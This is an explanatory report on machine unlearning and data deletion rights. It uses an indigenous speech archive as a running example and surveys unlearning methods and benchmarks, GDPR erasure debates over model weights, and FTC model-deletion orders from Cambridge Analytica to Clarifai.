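The replays covered only additional training of existing models on a single graphics processor, so they do not show that the method would work for training a large model from scratch. The record also keeps an identifier for each deleted item. X warns that this could conflict with a deletion policy if the identifiers contain personal information, as file names that include elders' names would.

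| Method | Work after a deletion | Accuracy | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole run | Loses only what the deleted data contributed | The rest of the training set |
| 20 random shards | One shard for one item; about 18.5 for 50 | Under 2 points lower on easy tasks; 19.45 lower on ImageNet | Separate models from the start |
| Recorded replay | Everything after the first deleted item | Same as a recorded run with blanks | A full record and saved weights |
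| Separate modules (FlexOlmo) | None; the user leaves the module out | Better than joint training in its own tests | Each owner's data in its own module |

None of the cheaper methods helps with a model that its developer trained in the ordinary way, as Bogen and colleagues point out about Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3 405B. Developers would have to choose one of these methods before anyone objected.

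### Approximate methods

When retraining is too expensive, developers adjust the existing weights. The best-known method, gradient ascent, runs the training rule in reverse. Ordinary training moves the weights so that the error on each batch shrinks. Gradient ascent takes items from the forget set and moves the weights so that the error grows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, g_t^{F}$$

where $g_t^F$ is the direction in which the error on the forget set grows fastest. This does not retrace the original path, just as subtracting logged adjustments would not.

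Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, that gradient ascent can badly damage a model's other abilities and depends heavily on its settings. The method raises the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the material to be removed. Much of the damage occurs because the loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the next word of a chant a probability of one half, its loss is 0.7. At one in a hundred the loss is 4.6, at one in a million it is 13.8, and the method keeps raising it. This distorts weights that the model also uses for everything else. Developers therefore usually train on a sample of the remaining data at the same time, which helps restore the model's normal performance, but removing the material and preserving performance often conflict.

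Negative preference optimisation makes the push weaken as it succeeds. For each item it compares the probability that the model now gives the text with the probability before unlearning began. If $r$ is the ratio of the two, the method reduces

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$ it starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Ren and colleagues report a proof that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

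In representation misdirection, the developer trains the model so that the numbers it computes between input and output become random when it processes material from the forget set. This makes the model's answers on that topic unreliable. Ren and colleagues class the method as suppression because the developer is not trying to recreate a model that never saw the material. They also review evidence that gradient ascent and its variants, which do aim at removal, may only suppress the material in practice.

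Theory offers firmer results for simpler statistical models. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) covers the case where a developer has the trained model, the forget set and only a small sample of the other data. It shows that the extra error, compared with retraining, depends on how large a share of the data is removed and how much that share differs from the rest. On Yelp reviews and UK Biobank health data, the method came close to retraining. It was designed to correct bias, not to guarantee that no trace of the removed data remained. The proof that no method can do better applies to a standard kind of regression. If something similar holds for speech models, the coastal archive's small share of the data (0.12%) would make it easier to remove, but the fact that nothing else in the data sounds like it would make removal harder.

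### What the benchmarks test

Researchers judge these methods with benchmarks, and Yoon and colleagues examined what four of the main ones measure:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors; in one version the model must forget 400 of 4,000 examples | Yes, for the probabilities of right and wrong answers |
| MUSE | Six criteria, including word-for-word copying, knowledge, and traces that a membership test can detect | For the membership test, but not for copying or knowledge |
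| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world, including under attempts to draw it out | No |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security risks | No; it has no defined forget set |

TOFU has the soundest design, but Yoon and colleagues found later studies that used it without the retrained model and counted any failure to answer as success, which is misleading. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about the coastal people's stories. The original model gets 80 right. A model retrained without the archive gets 15, by guessing or from other sources. A model that refuses every question gets none. A score that rewards wrong answers would rank the refusing model best, even though the developer was supposed to match the retrained one.

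X's replay shows the opposite problem. It matched the run with blanks exactly, but by a benchmark's standards the deletion barely worked. X trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, further on all 4,000 TOFU examples and then removed 400 of them by replay. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the scores before and after the deletion differed by 0.015, while both differed by about 0.21 from those of a reference model that had never trained on the 400. X draws no conclusion about forgetting from these numbers, because the reference model came from a different training run and X did not measure how much the further training had taught the model about the 400 examples.

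More worryingly, content that seems to be gone can return. Yoon and colleagues cite a series of studies in which models produced supposedly forgotten content when questions were reworded or put in other languages. The content also came back after small amounts of further training, and after quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that a model fits on a smaller computer. People who download open-weight models routinely train and quantize them without trying to recover anything. A developer that suppressed a restricted chant and then published the weights could not promise that the chant would stay hidden.

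A test with planted data supports the same conclusion. Researchers added corrupted items to a training set to give a model a specific fault, then used unlearning methods to remove the items. Yoon and colleagues report that the fault often remained, across several kinds of attack and model. This is a good test because the fault is a change in behaviour, not a text the model can stop repeating.

Unlearning can also cause unintended damage. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing some facts may change a model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions, in ways that are hard to predict. If a developer suppressed one people's chants, the model might become worse at their language as a whole, including for community members who rely on the model.

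The coastal people could partly check a company's work by repeating the membership test on their 1,000 recordings. The test wrongly flags 1% of unused items, so after real removal it should still flag about 10 recordings. If it still flagged 200, the company would have removed little. Flagging none would also be suspicious, since the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000 if the results are independent. It would suggest the company had made the model unusually bad at these recordings instead of unfamiliar with them. Even a passing result would not prove removal. Bourtoule and colleagues note that nobody can measure an item's influence from the weights, and they suggest that regulators audit the developer's code.

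### Choosing what to remove for a language or a style

Unlearning, as defined, requires a list of items to remove, but communities often object to something broader, such as the use of their language, designs or knowledge. Bogen and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with Spiderman. A developer that removes only the copyrighted images will miss photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but also from drawing much else. Yoon and colleagues raise a similar question about the novelist Stephen King, since "forget Stephen King" could mean his biography, his books, quotations from them or other people's discussions of them.

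The coastal people could choose among at least three forget sets:

- Their own 120 hours. The developer can identify these clips if it kept a record of where they came from. A model retrained without them might still know parts of the language from other sources.
- Everything in the language. This would include a visiting linguist's tapes, a missionary's hymnal and videos by members abroad who want the language online. The developer would have to find it all, and automatic language detection makes mistakes, as the mislabelled Welsh audio in Whisper's data showed.
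- Everything about the people. This would include news reports, court records and neighbouring peoples' stories about them. Much of it belongs to others, who may have good reasons to keep it.

The first list is the easiest to defend, because the archive can show where each item came from. The third is close to a demand that other people stop talking about the community. The second is the hardest case, because a language belongs to its speakers collectively but no one has authority over everything said in it. A request to remove a language would at least need the consent that the kaitiakitanga licence and similar rules require, and people who want the language in the model would have a claim to be heard.

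Deleting everything on even the widest list may not remove a language completely. Related languages share sounds and words, so a model that has learned one may manage a little of the other. Bogen and colleagues say removal cannot eliminate this general ability to guess, because removal works on pieces of data and not on patterns that a model has inferred across them. A style is even harder to remove, because carvers and weavers in many places use similar lines, and a model can imitate a style from copies and tourist souvenirs.

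The closest tests of whether a community's material can be removed come from research on removing whole categories of data. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) describes image classifiers that had to be entirely retrained to remove one category, such as all the pictures of one kind of object. The researchers then turned to sharded training, which divides the data into subsets so that a deletion affects only some parts of the model. A developer of speech models could divide its data by language. A people's knowledge would be harder to separate because, unlike the pictures in an image category, it doesn't come labeled.

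When a community's objection is broad, controlling what the model outputs may be the more honest remedy. The developer and the community would agree on what the model should not produce, and neither would call this unlearning. Retraining without the material remains the better standard when there is a clear record of its origin.

### Coordinated deletion requests

Most researchers test unlearning on randomly chosen items, but real requests will come from people who talk to each other. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a guild of romance novelists that votes on whether all its members should ask for deletion. The paper calls such requests collective because the people making them can use knowledge of the wider training set, while an individual requester knows only her own data and the model.

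The coastal elders have the same reason to coordinate, because one withdrawal on its own would barely change a model. If, as a simplification, a model can handle the language with recordings from at least 20 of the 60 elders, 41 would have to withdraw before it lost the language. The Shapley value is a fairer measure of each elder's contribution. In this example, it is the chance that an elder is the twentieth to be added when all 60 are added in random order, and so brings the model to the threshold. Each elder has a 1 in 60 chance, and the contributions add up to the whole.

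Cianfarani and Cohen used Shapley values to choose which items to delete from image classifiers so as to damage the model as much as possible. These requests did clearly more damage than random ones. They also show mathematically that people can have more effect by making requests collectively than individually, and by reacting to each update of the model than by fixing their requests in advance. They compare the practice with a "data strike", in which people withhold their data from a company as workers withhold labour.

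These results apply to simple mathematical settings and images, and to requesters who want to do harm, which most communities do not. The coastal people would probably rather have a say over the model than ruin it, but the power to withdraw a language gives them bargaining power.

Communities lose much of that power when a model's weights are published. In another of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, a company lets people test a model and ask for deletion before it publishes the weights. Bob sees no problem and does not ask. The company then deletes other people's data, which changes the model, and the published version reproduces Bob's personal information. By then it is too late for him to do anything. If a developer published a speech model in this way, a community would have to decide whether to ask for deletion before it had seen the final version.

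The guarantee of sharded training assumes that deletion requests do not depend on earlier versions of the model. Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier work showing that the guarantee fails when they do, because the choice of what to delete next can carry traces of data already deleted. It would therefore not hold for a community that tested each new version and based further requests on the results.

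Coordinated deletion can also hurt community members who leave their data in. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports that when most of the deleted data comes from one group, such as an ethnic group, the model gets worse for that group. A speech recogniser, for example, would make more mistakes for the remaining speakers. The paper proposes a way to unlearn data while preserving the model's performance for the group. A community that objects to the use of its data may see this as keeping what it asked the developer to remove, while a member who uses the speech recogniser at a clinic may want that performance preserved.

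### When a deletion exposes someone else

Deleting one person's data can reveal information about people who never asked for a deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with a median, the middle value in a list. Suppose an archive publishes the median age of five singers aged 61, 68, 74, 80 and 91, which is 74. The singer aged 80 withdraws, and the archive publishes the new median, 68, using the paper's convention of taking the lower of the two middle values. Anyone who compares the two figures learns the age of another singer, who hadn't asked for a deletion.

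Withdrawing also exposes the person who withdraws, a risk researchers have known about for longer. In the earlier example of a genetic study, 80 of 200 gene copies were the variant of interest, and after one woman withdrew, 78 of 198 were. The difference, 2 of 2, shows that both of her copies were the variant. Nobody could have worked this out if the researchers had ignored her request.

Cohen and colleagues prove that deletion can expose other people's data even when the original computation protects it, so the problem is not limited to medians and exact counts, which a critic could call unsafe anyway. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform while protecting everyone in the dataset, as long as nobody deletes anything. If the organisation handles each deletion by perfect retraining and publishes the new result, someone who controls a small number of entries can work out almost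 all the others. The standard definition of unlearning allows this because it requires each new result to match retraining but does not limit what the series of results reveals.

An alternative proposal is that someone who sees the original model and then sends deletion requests should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what that model and the deleted items already reveal. This still allows simple services such as exact totals and public message boards, which some stricter privacy definitions rule out.

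In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as keeping results up to date, with privacy as a separate requirement. They ask for algorithms whose answers depend only on the remaining data, and whose whole series of answers reveals little about any one person. Algorithms usually protect privacy by adding random noise. For totals, clustering and histograms, they meet both requirements with essentially no more error than privacy alone would cause. For counting the different values in a dataset, they prove that combining the two requirements reduces accuracy even in the easiest cases.

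These papers cover statistics and specially constructed tasks, so they do not show how much a series of retrained speech models would reveal about the speakers who stayed in. But they suggest that a developer should avoid publishing a new version after every request, since each version gives outsiders another model to compare. One joint request from a community is therefore safer and cheaper than sixty separate ones. However, if the old weights are public, anyone can still compare them with the new ones and see what the community as a whole had contributed.

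## Erasure requests under European data protection law

A developer can usually refuse a community's request to remove its recordings, but individuals have a stronger position under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 17 lets a person require an organisation to erase personal data about her, and a regulator can enforce the request. She doesn't have to own the recording or show that its use harmed her. However, the right belongs to the individual, not the community, and regulators disagree about whether it covers a model's weights.

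### From the letter to the reply

Suppose one of the sixty elders in the coastal archive now lives in Finland, and the company that scraped the archive runs its European business from Dublin. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to foreign ones that offer services to people there or monitor them. An elder living outside the EU would probably have no claim against a company without a European office.

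The elder's recordings are personal data because they are information about an identifiable living person. Anything that reveals her health, religion or ethnic origin gets extra protection. Her letter needs one of the six grounds in Article 17, and three are worth considering:

- **Withdrawn consent.** This doesn't help her, since the company never asked for her consent.
- **Objection.** Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use data without consent if their interest outweighs the effect on people. She can object for reasons to do with her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.
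- **Unlawful use.** If the company had no valid legal basis for using her recordings, it must erase them.

The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, legal claims, and archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair. A university with a language archive could rely on the archiving and research exception more easily than a company selling a speech recogniser.

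The company has one month to answer. It can take two more if the request is complex, but must tell her within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and explain how to complain to a regulator. If it shows that it cannot tell which data are hers, it can also decline to act until she supplies enough information to find them. Scraped clips rarely name the speaker, so this is a serious obstacle. A list of her recordings from the archive, with their web addresses, would help more than a general demand.

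A full search would cover five places:

| Where the data may be | What erasure would involve | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped files | Deleting her two hours of sound, including backups | Finding them without the speakers' names |
| Training set | Deleting her 240 clips and their transcripts | Copies scraped from other websites |
| Weights | Retraining, or an attempt at unlearning | Regulators disagree about whether the weights contain her data |
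| Outputs | Deleting stored outputs about her and preventing new ones | A filter must recognise her name, voice or stories |
| Other companies | Telling those that received the data about the erasure | The company may not know who they are |

If the weights do contain her data, a developer that published them would also have to take reasonable steps to tell others that she wants copies erased. It could post a notice where people download the model, but the GDPR doesn't require it to get every copy back.

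### The case that weights contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that erasure requests do not require changes to a model's weights. It covers only language models, which split text into fragments, so the invented name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how often such fragments occur together in different contexts. According to the commissioner, the weights hold general patterns of language and no information about a particular Mia Müller.

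The paper compares these fragments with data that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as internet addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of those singles out or describes a person, but a fragment of a name does neither. The commissioner concludes that storing a language model is not processing personal data, so people can demand erasure from the company's inputs and outputs but not from the model. Training still has to comply with the GDPR, but a breach at that stage doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

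The commissioner gives two answers to the objection that models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. A model may produce a true statement by coincidence, and deliberate extraction takes expertise, money and access to the original training data for comparison. Under the Court's case law, data is not personal if identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or illegal means.

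The argument that a model holds no personal data because it stores only fragments is weak. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of codes that mean nothing on their own, and the name is still personal data because a computer can put it back together. The commissioner replies that no key restores a model's whole training set, but an elder's request to erase one story depends only on whether that story can be recovered.

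The argument about effort is stronger, especially for ordinary facts about ordinary people that appeared once in the training data. It is less convincing when a community has the original recordings, because an elder can compare a model's output with her own copy without needing the company's training set. If the weights are public, anyone can also test the model without the company's filters.

Other German regulators have taken a different view. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's regulator thinks a person may be identifiable from data encoded as numbers. The federal commissioner (BfDI, 2025) states that language models can reproduce personal information word for word from their training data.

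### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national regulators, for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

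A model built to provide information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. An elder whose voice a company had cloned would therefore have a strong claim against the model itself.

Any other model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions for every person in the training data:

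1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

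The developer has to supply the evidence, such as records of its data sources, privacy measures and test results. If a regulator cannot confirm from these that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This helps an elder who has no access to the model's weights, provided a regulator takes up her case.

The two regulators also differ over membership tests. The EDPB lists them among the attacks a model should withstand. The HmbBfDI considers that they show only how likely it is that the developer used an item in training, not whether the model stores it.

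I think the Board's position is stronger, because people can test what can be obtained from a model. The opinion also carries more weight than a discussion paper, since the Board can issue a binding decision against a regulator that does not follow it. But the test does not protect against the diffuse influence of the recordings. For example, a speech recogniser that learned its long vowels from sixty elders would probably pass if it could not reproduce anything that identifies one of them.

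### What regulators may order

If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) states that regulators may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both if partial erasure is not possible. The order must be proportionate. Regulators can weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could repair the breach by retraining.

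An order to erase a large model at one elder's request is therefore very unlikely. Her two hours are 0.002% of the 100,000-hour training set, and retraining could cost millions. A regulator would have more reason to act if it found that the company had no legal basis for any of its scraped data, since the breach would then affect many people.

What happens after unlawful training depends on the model:

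- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the regulator decides case by case whether that use is unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked how the developer obtained the data. It cannot easily plead ignorance after a regulator or court has found a breach.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make that use unlawful.

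A developer could therefore scrape the archive unlawfully, make sure its model discloses nothing about any speaker, and keep using the model. A regulator could still punish the original breach and order erasure, but the elder would have no continuing claim over what the model learned.

### Complaints and what developers do

A successful complaint can lead to a narrow order. In 2020 Matthias Marx, a Hamburg resident, complained about Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photographs to build a face recognition service. In January 2021 the Hamburg regulator told Clearview to delete the hash value, a string of numbers calculated from his face that its software used to recognise him. The regulator did not order Clearview to delete the photographs, and the decision covered nobody else.

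The case doesn't contradict the regulator's later paper, because a number used to recognise one man is an identifier, unlike a language model's weights. The elder could probably have a voiceprint deleted for the same reason, since it identifies a person by their voice.

Chatbot developers mostly respond to erasure requests by blocking outputs and leaving the data out of future training. In April 2023 the Italian regulator let OpenAI restore ChatGPT in Italy, a month after stopping the company from using Italians' data. By then OpenAI had added a form for objecting to training and a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information, though it said it could not correct such information. When a public figure asked it a year later to correct or erase a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.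 The person complained to the Austrian regulator.

EDPB treats output filters as a safeguard that may help a developer justify its use of data, and does not state that a filter satisfies an erasure request. It also notes that measures affecting outputs may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Its list of further safeguards includes some that would help communities more:

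- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object;
- an opt-out that requires no reasons;
- erasure on request even where Article 17 does not require it;
- a procedure for reporting that a model has reproduced personal data;
- leaving out websites that object to scraping.

All five options in the table are voluntary unless another part of the GDPR requires them in a particular case, and most work only before training. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that approximate unlearning and output blocking are often too imprecise to satisfy Article 17 fully. They would match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning up to deletion of the model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) treat output blocking as separate from unlearning in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, as do Yoon and colleagues.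 If a company writes to an elder that it has "removed" her data, she should ask which of the five places in the table it means.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has paid more attention to objections than to erasure. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews the Commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has a section on the right to object but none on erasure. Objecting before training is the only step that keeps a recording out of a model's weights without unlearning.

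### Proposals to change the law

The European Commission wants to amend the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its proposed Article 88c would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. According to the advocacy group EAIF (2026), developers would still have to pass the usual balancing test, and people would have a right to object, which companies could not override.

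Member states opposed the article at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft from April 2026 that rejected it. They had changed their minds by 21 October, when they agreed the negotiating position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, describes the main points:

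- Developers could use personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, in a new Article 88bis, without asking for consent.
- Safeguards and the ordinary right to object would apply to all AI uses, whatever their legal basis.
- Sensitive data, such as health data, could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

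The last point matters most for trained models because it would make blocking a lawful substitute for deletion in some cases. Companies and regulators would probably argue over what counts as "impossible". Retraining a model without an elder's account of her illness is possible but expensive, so developers would have to do it under a strict reading, while almost all of them would be excused under a loose one.

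*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" and says the safeguards the Council added already apply to all uses of personal data. This is true of the right to object, which in the Council's version is the existing Article 21 right and lets companies refuse if they have compelling grounds. Supporters can answer that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the change would mainly settle a legal dispute. Even so, the change would make it harder for an elder to argue that the training was unlawful, which is one of her two useful grounds for erasure.

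White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data. The disagreement about weights would therefore continue. None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council must negotiate with the Commission. Meanwhile, regulators are applying the current rules. The Irish Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

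### The dead, the songs and the people as a group

The GDPR protects living individuals and lets member states decide whether to protect the dead. A few do, including Denmark, which extends protection for ten years after death, and Italy, which lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's rights. Neither rule helps with most old recordings.

Suppose 40 of the 60 elders have died. The 20 still alive can request erasure of 40 of the 120 hours, but nobody can use the GDPR to demand erasure of the rest. Even if all 20 succeeded and the company retrained the model, the model would probably retain the language, since removing it took 41 withdrawals in the earlier example.

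The right also excludes much of what communities care about most:

- A chant whose composer died centuries ago is not information about a living person. A living singer can ask for the erasure of her performance, but not of the same chant in someone else's voice.
- A story is personal data only where it concerns an identifiable living person, so a creation story is outside the law and gossip about a neighbour is inside it.
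- A language, an accent or a style of carving belongs to no identifiable individual.
- A finding about a whole people, like the one about inbreeding among the Havasupai, is not data about any one member.

An individual right can also conflict with collective decisions. An elder may let a company use her recordings even if the community's council objects. Or she could request erasure under Article 17 from an EU-based community organisation that had trained its own model with the council's approval.

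Representative complaints solve part of this problem. Under Article 80, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her. The organisation must be set up under the law of an EU country, have public-interest aims and work on data protection. A station like Te Hiku would not qualify, so the coastal people would need a European partner. Countries may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, which would help elders who fear publicity or don't know that a company has used their voices.

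In either case the organisation enforces the rights of individuals. Twenty elders who complain together save money and can show a regulator that the breach affected more than one person, but they cannot claim for the other 40 or for the language. A collective action can also fail. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, partly because users could object before the training began.

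### California's deletion right

California's consumer privacy law gives residents a right to have businesses delete their personal information. Since January 2025 the law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are "capable of outputting" it. This settles by statute much of what European regulators still dispute, and the test is close to the Board's second condition.

The right also covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself, so it does not clearly reach recordings that a company scraped from an archive's website. The law excludes much information that is already public. An elder living in California could probably make a voice app delete what she had said to it, but she would have a weaker claim than her sister in Finland over recordings that volunteers had put online. Like the GDPR, the law gives no rights to a people as a group.

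## Orders to delete models: from Cambridge Analytica to Clarifai

European regulators can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, but they are very unlikely to do so over one elder's recordings. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. Nobody has to work out what the disputed data contributed to the weights, because the company destroys the whole model.

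### Cambridge Analytica, 2019

In 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook data through a personality survey app. At least 250,000 Americans took the survey, and the app also gathered data about 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Half of the participants at first refused access to their profiles, so the company added a promise not to download names or other identifying information. The app still downloaded their Facebook IDs, which link to their profiles. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan trained an algorithm on the survey answers and Facebook "likes", and used it to score the personalities of friends who had not taken the survey.

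The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to delete both the Facebook data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from it, because deleting the data alone would have left the company's algorithm intact. The company had ten days to do this and to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and 30 days to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The phrase "in whole or in part" extends the order to any model trained on the data, even if the data made up only a small share of the training material.

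The FTC barely explained this clause. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody contested the order. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC write orders broad enough to prevent similar future violations. He then described the deletion clause in one sentence, without discussing why it covered algorithms.

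The case also showed the risk of relying on a company's word that it has deleted data. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections certified that they had, but Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data, models based on it, or both.

### Everalbum and the later orders

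Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company promised not to apply face recognition unless users turned it on, then turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

The FTC's 2021 settlement, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. Biometric information here includes voices and genetic data as well as faces, so similar wording would fit a model trained on elders' recordings. Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the case with the FTC's 2019 settlements with Google and Facebook, which let both companies keep technology they had improved with unlawfully used data.

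The company, renamed Paravision, survived. About a year later, it reported to the FTC that it had deleted everything and that the face recognition it was selling came from other images: public datasets, photographs of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. The FTC required these statements under penalty of perjury and could demand documents and interviews, but the order did not provide for an outside audit of the deletion.

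By early 2025, the FTC had used the remedy in at least nine more settlements after Cambridge Analytica. In a law review article, Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces how the terms varied:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Deletion, in nearly the same words as for Everalbum |
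| Ring (2023) | Its treatment of customers' video recordings | Deletion, unless "technically infeasible" |
| Amazon (2023) | Keeping children's Alexa recordings and training speech recognition on them | Amazon kept them, but could not use deleted recordings for future models |
| Rite Aid (2024) | A face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals | Deletion of models derived from the customers' images |

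Amazon's case is the closest to a dispute over a community's speech. The FTC alleged that the company had unlawfully kept recordings of children's voices and used them to train its software to understand children, but Amazon did not have to delete the software.

### The legal basis

No statute mentions model deletion, and by 2025 no court had ruled on whether the FTC may order it. The agency obtains nearly all its privacy orders through settlements, in which companies give up the right to challenge them. In a 2021 article, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it, and that the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation was enough to justify the remedy.

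Model deletion matters more because the FTC has little power to make companies pay. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to make companies pay back past gains. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives this ruling because it involves no payment and prevents future use. The FTC also cannot fine most companies for a first privacy violation. In a letter to a member of the public, it urged Congress to change this.

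### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the chief executive of the AI company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for its users' photographs. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million photographs, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, and the companies signed no agreement limiting what it could do with the data.

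OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with certain kinds of company, but Clarifai was not one of them, so OkCupid had to give users a chance to opt out first. After *The New York Times* reported the transfer in 2019, OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false. The FTC opened an investigation and had to go to court to make the company hand over information. The FTC filed its case on 30 March 2026, together with a settlement the defendants had already signed.

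Clarifai's deletion of the photographs and models was not a term of that settlement, although some reports present it as one. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which lasts for 20 years, forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas to misrepresent how they handle personal data. It also requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require any deletion or payment, or require the companies to tell users what happened. It does not name Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of breaking the law.

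Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports both statements but attributes only the first to a document. It is unclear why Clarifai certified the deletion, though the FTC may have separately asked it to.

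#### Who checked the deletion

Nobody outside Clarifai is known to have verified the deletion. The FTC required a compliance report from Everalbum, but it cannot use the OkCupid settlement to require one from Clarifai, which has no continuing duties under that settlement. The Cambridge Analytica certificates are a good reason to want more than a letter. An auditor would need to see the company's list of models, the data each one was trained on, and any later model built from an earlier model's weights. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that derived or licensed models might still exist elsewhere.

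The OkCupid order probably lacks a deletion clause because OkCupid had no models to delete and Clarifai was not a defendant. The FTC's lack of power to fine OkCupid does not explain the omission, since Everalbum also paid no fine but had to delete its models. The FTC could still have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete its models, as it had required Rite Aid to ask third parties that received Rite Aid's data.

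The Next Web reports that lawyers consider this order lighter than many of the FTC's earlier privacy settlements. Trahan said the agency should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson called the issue "completely baseless" and blamed Democrats.

#### What the use of the photographs was worth

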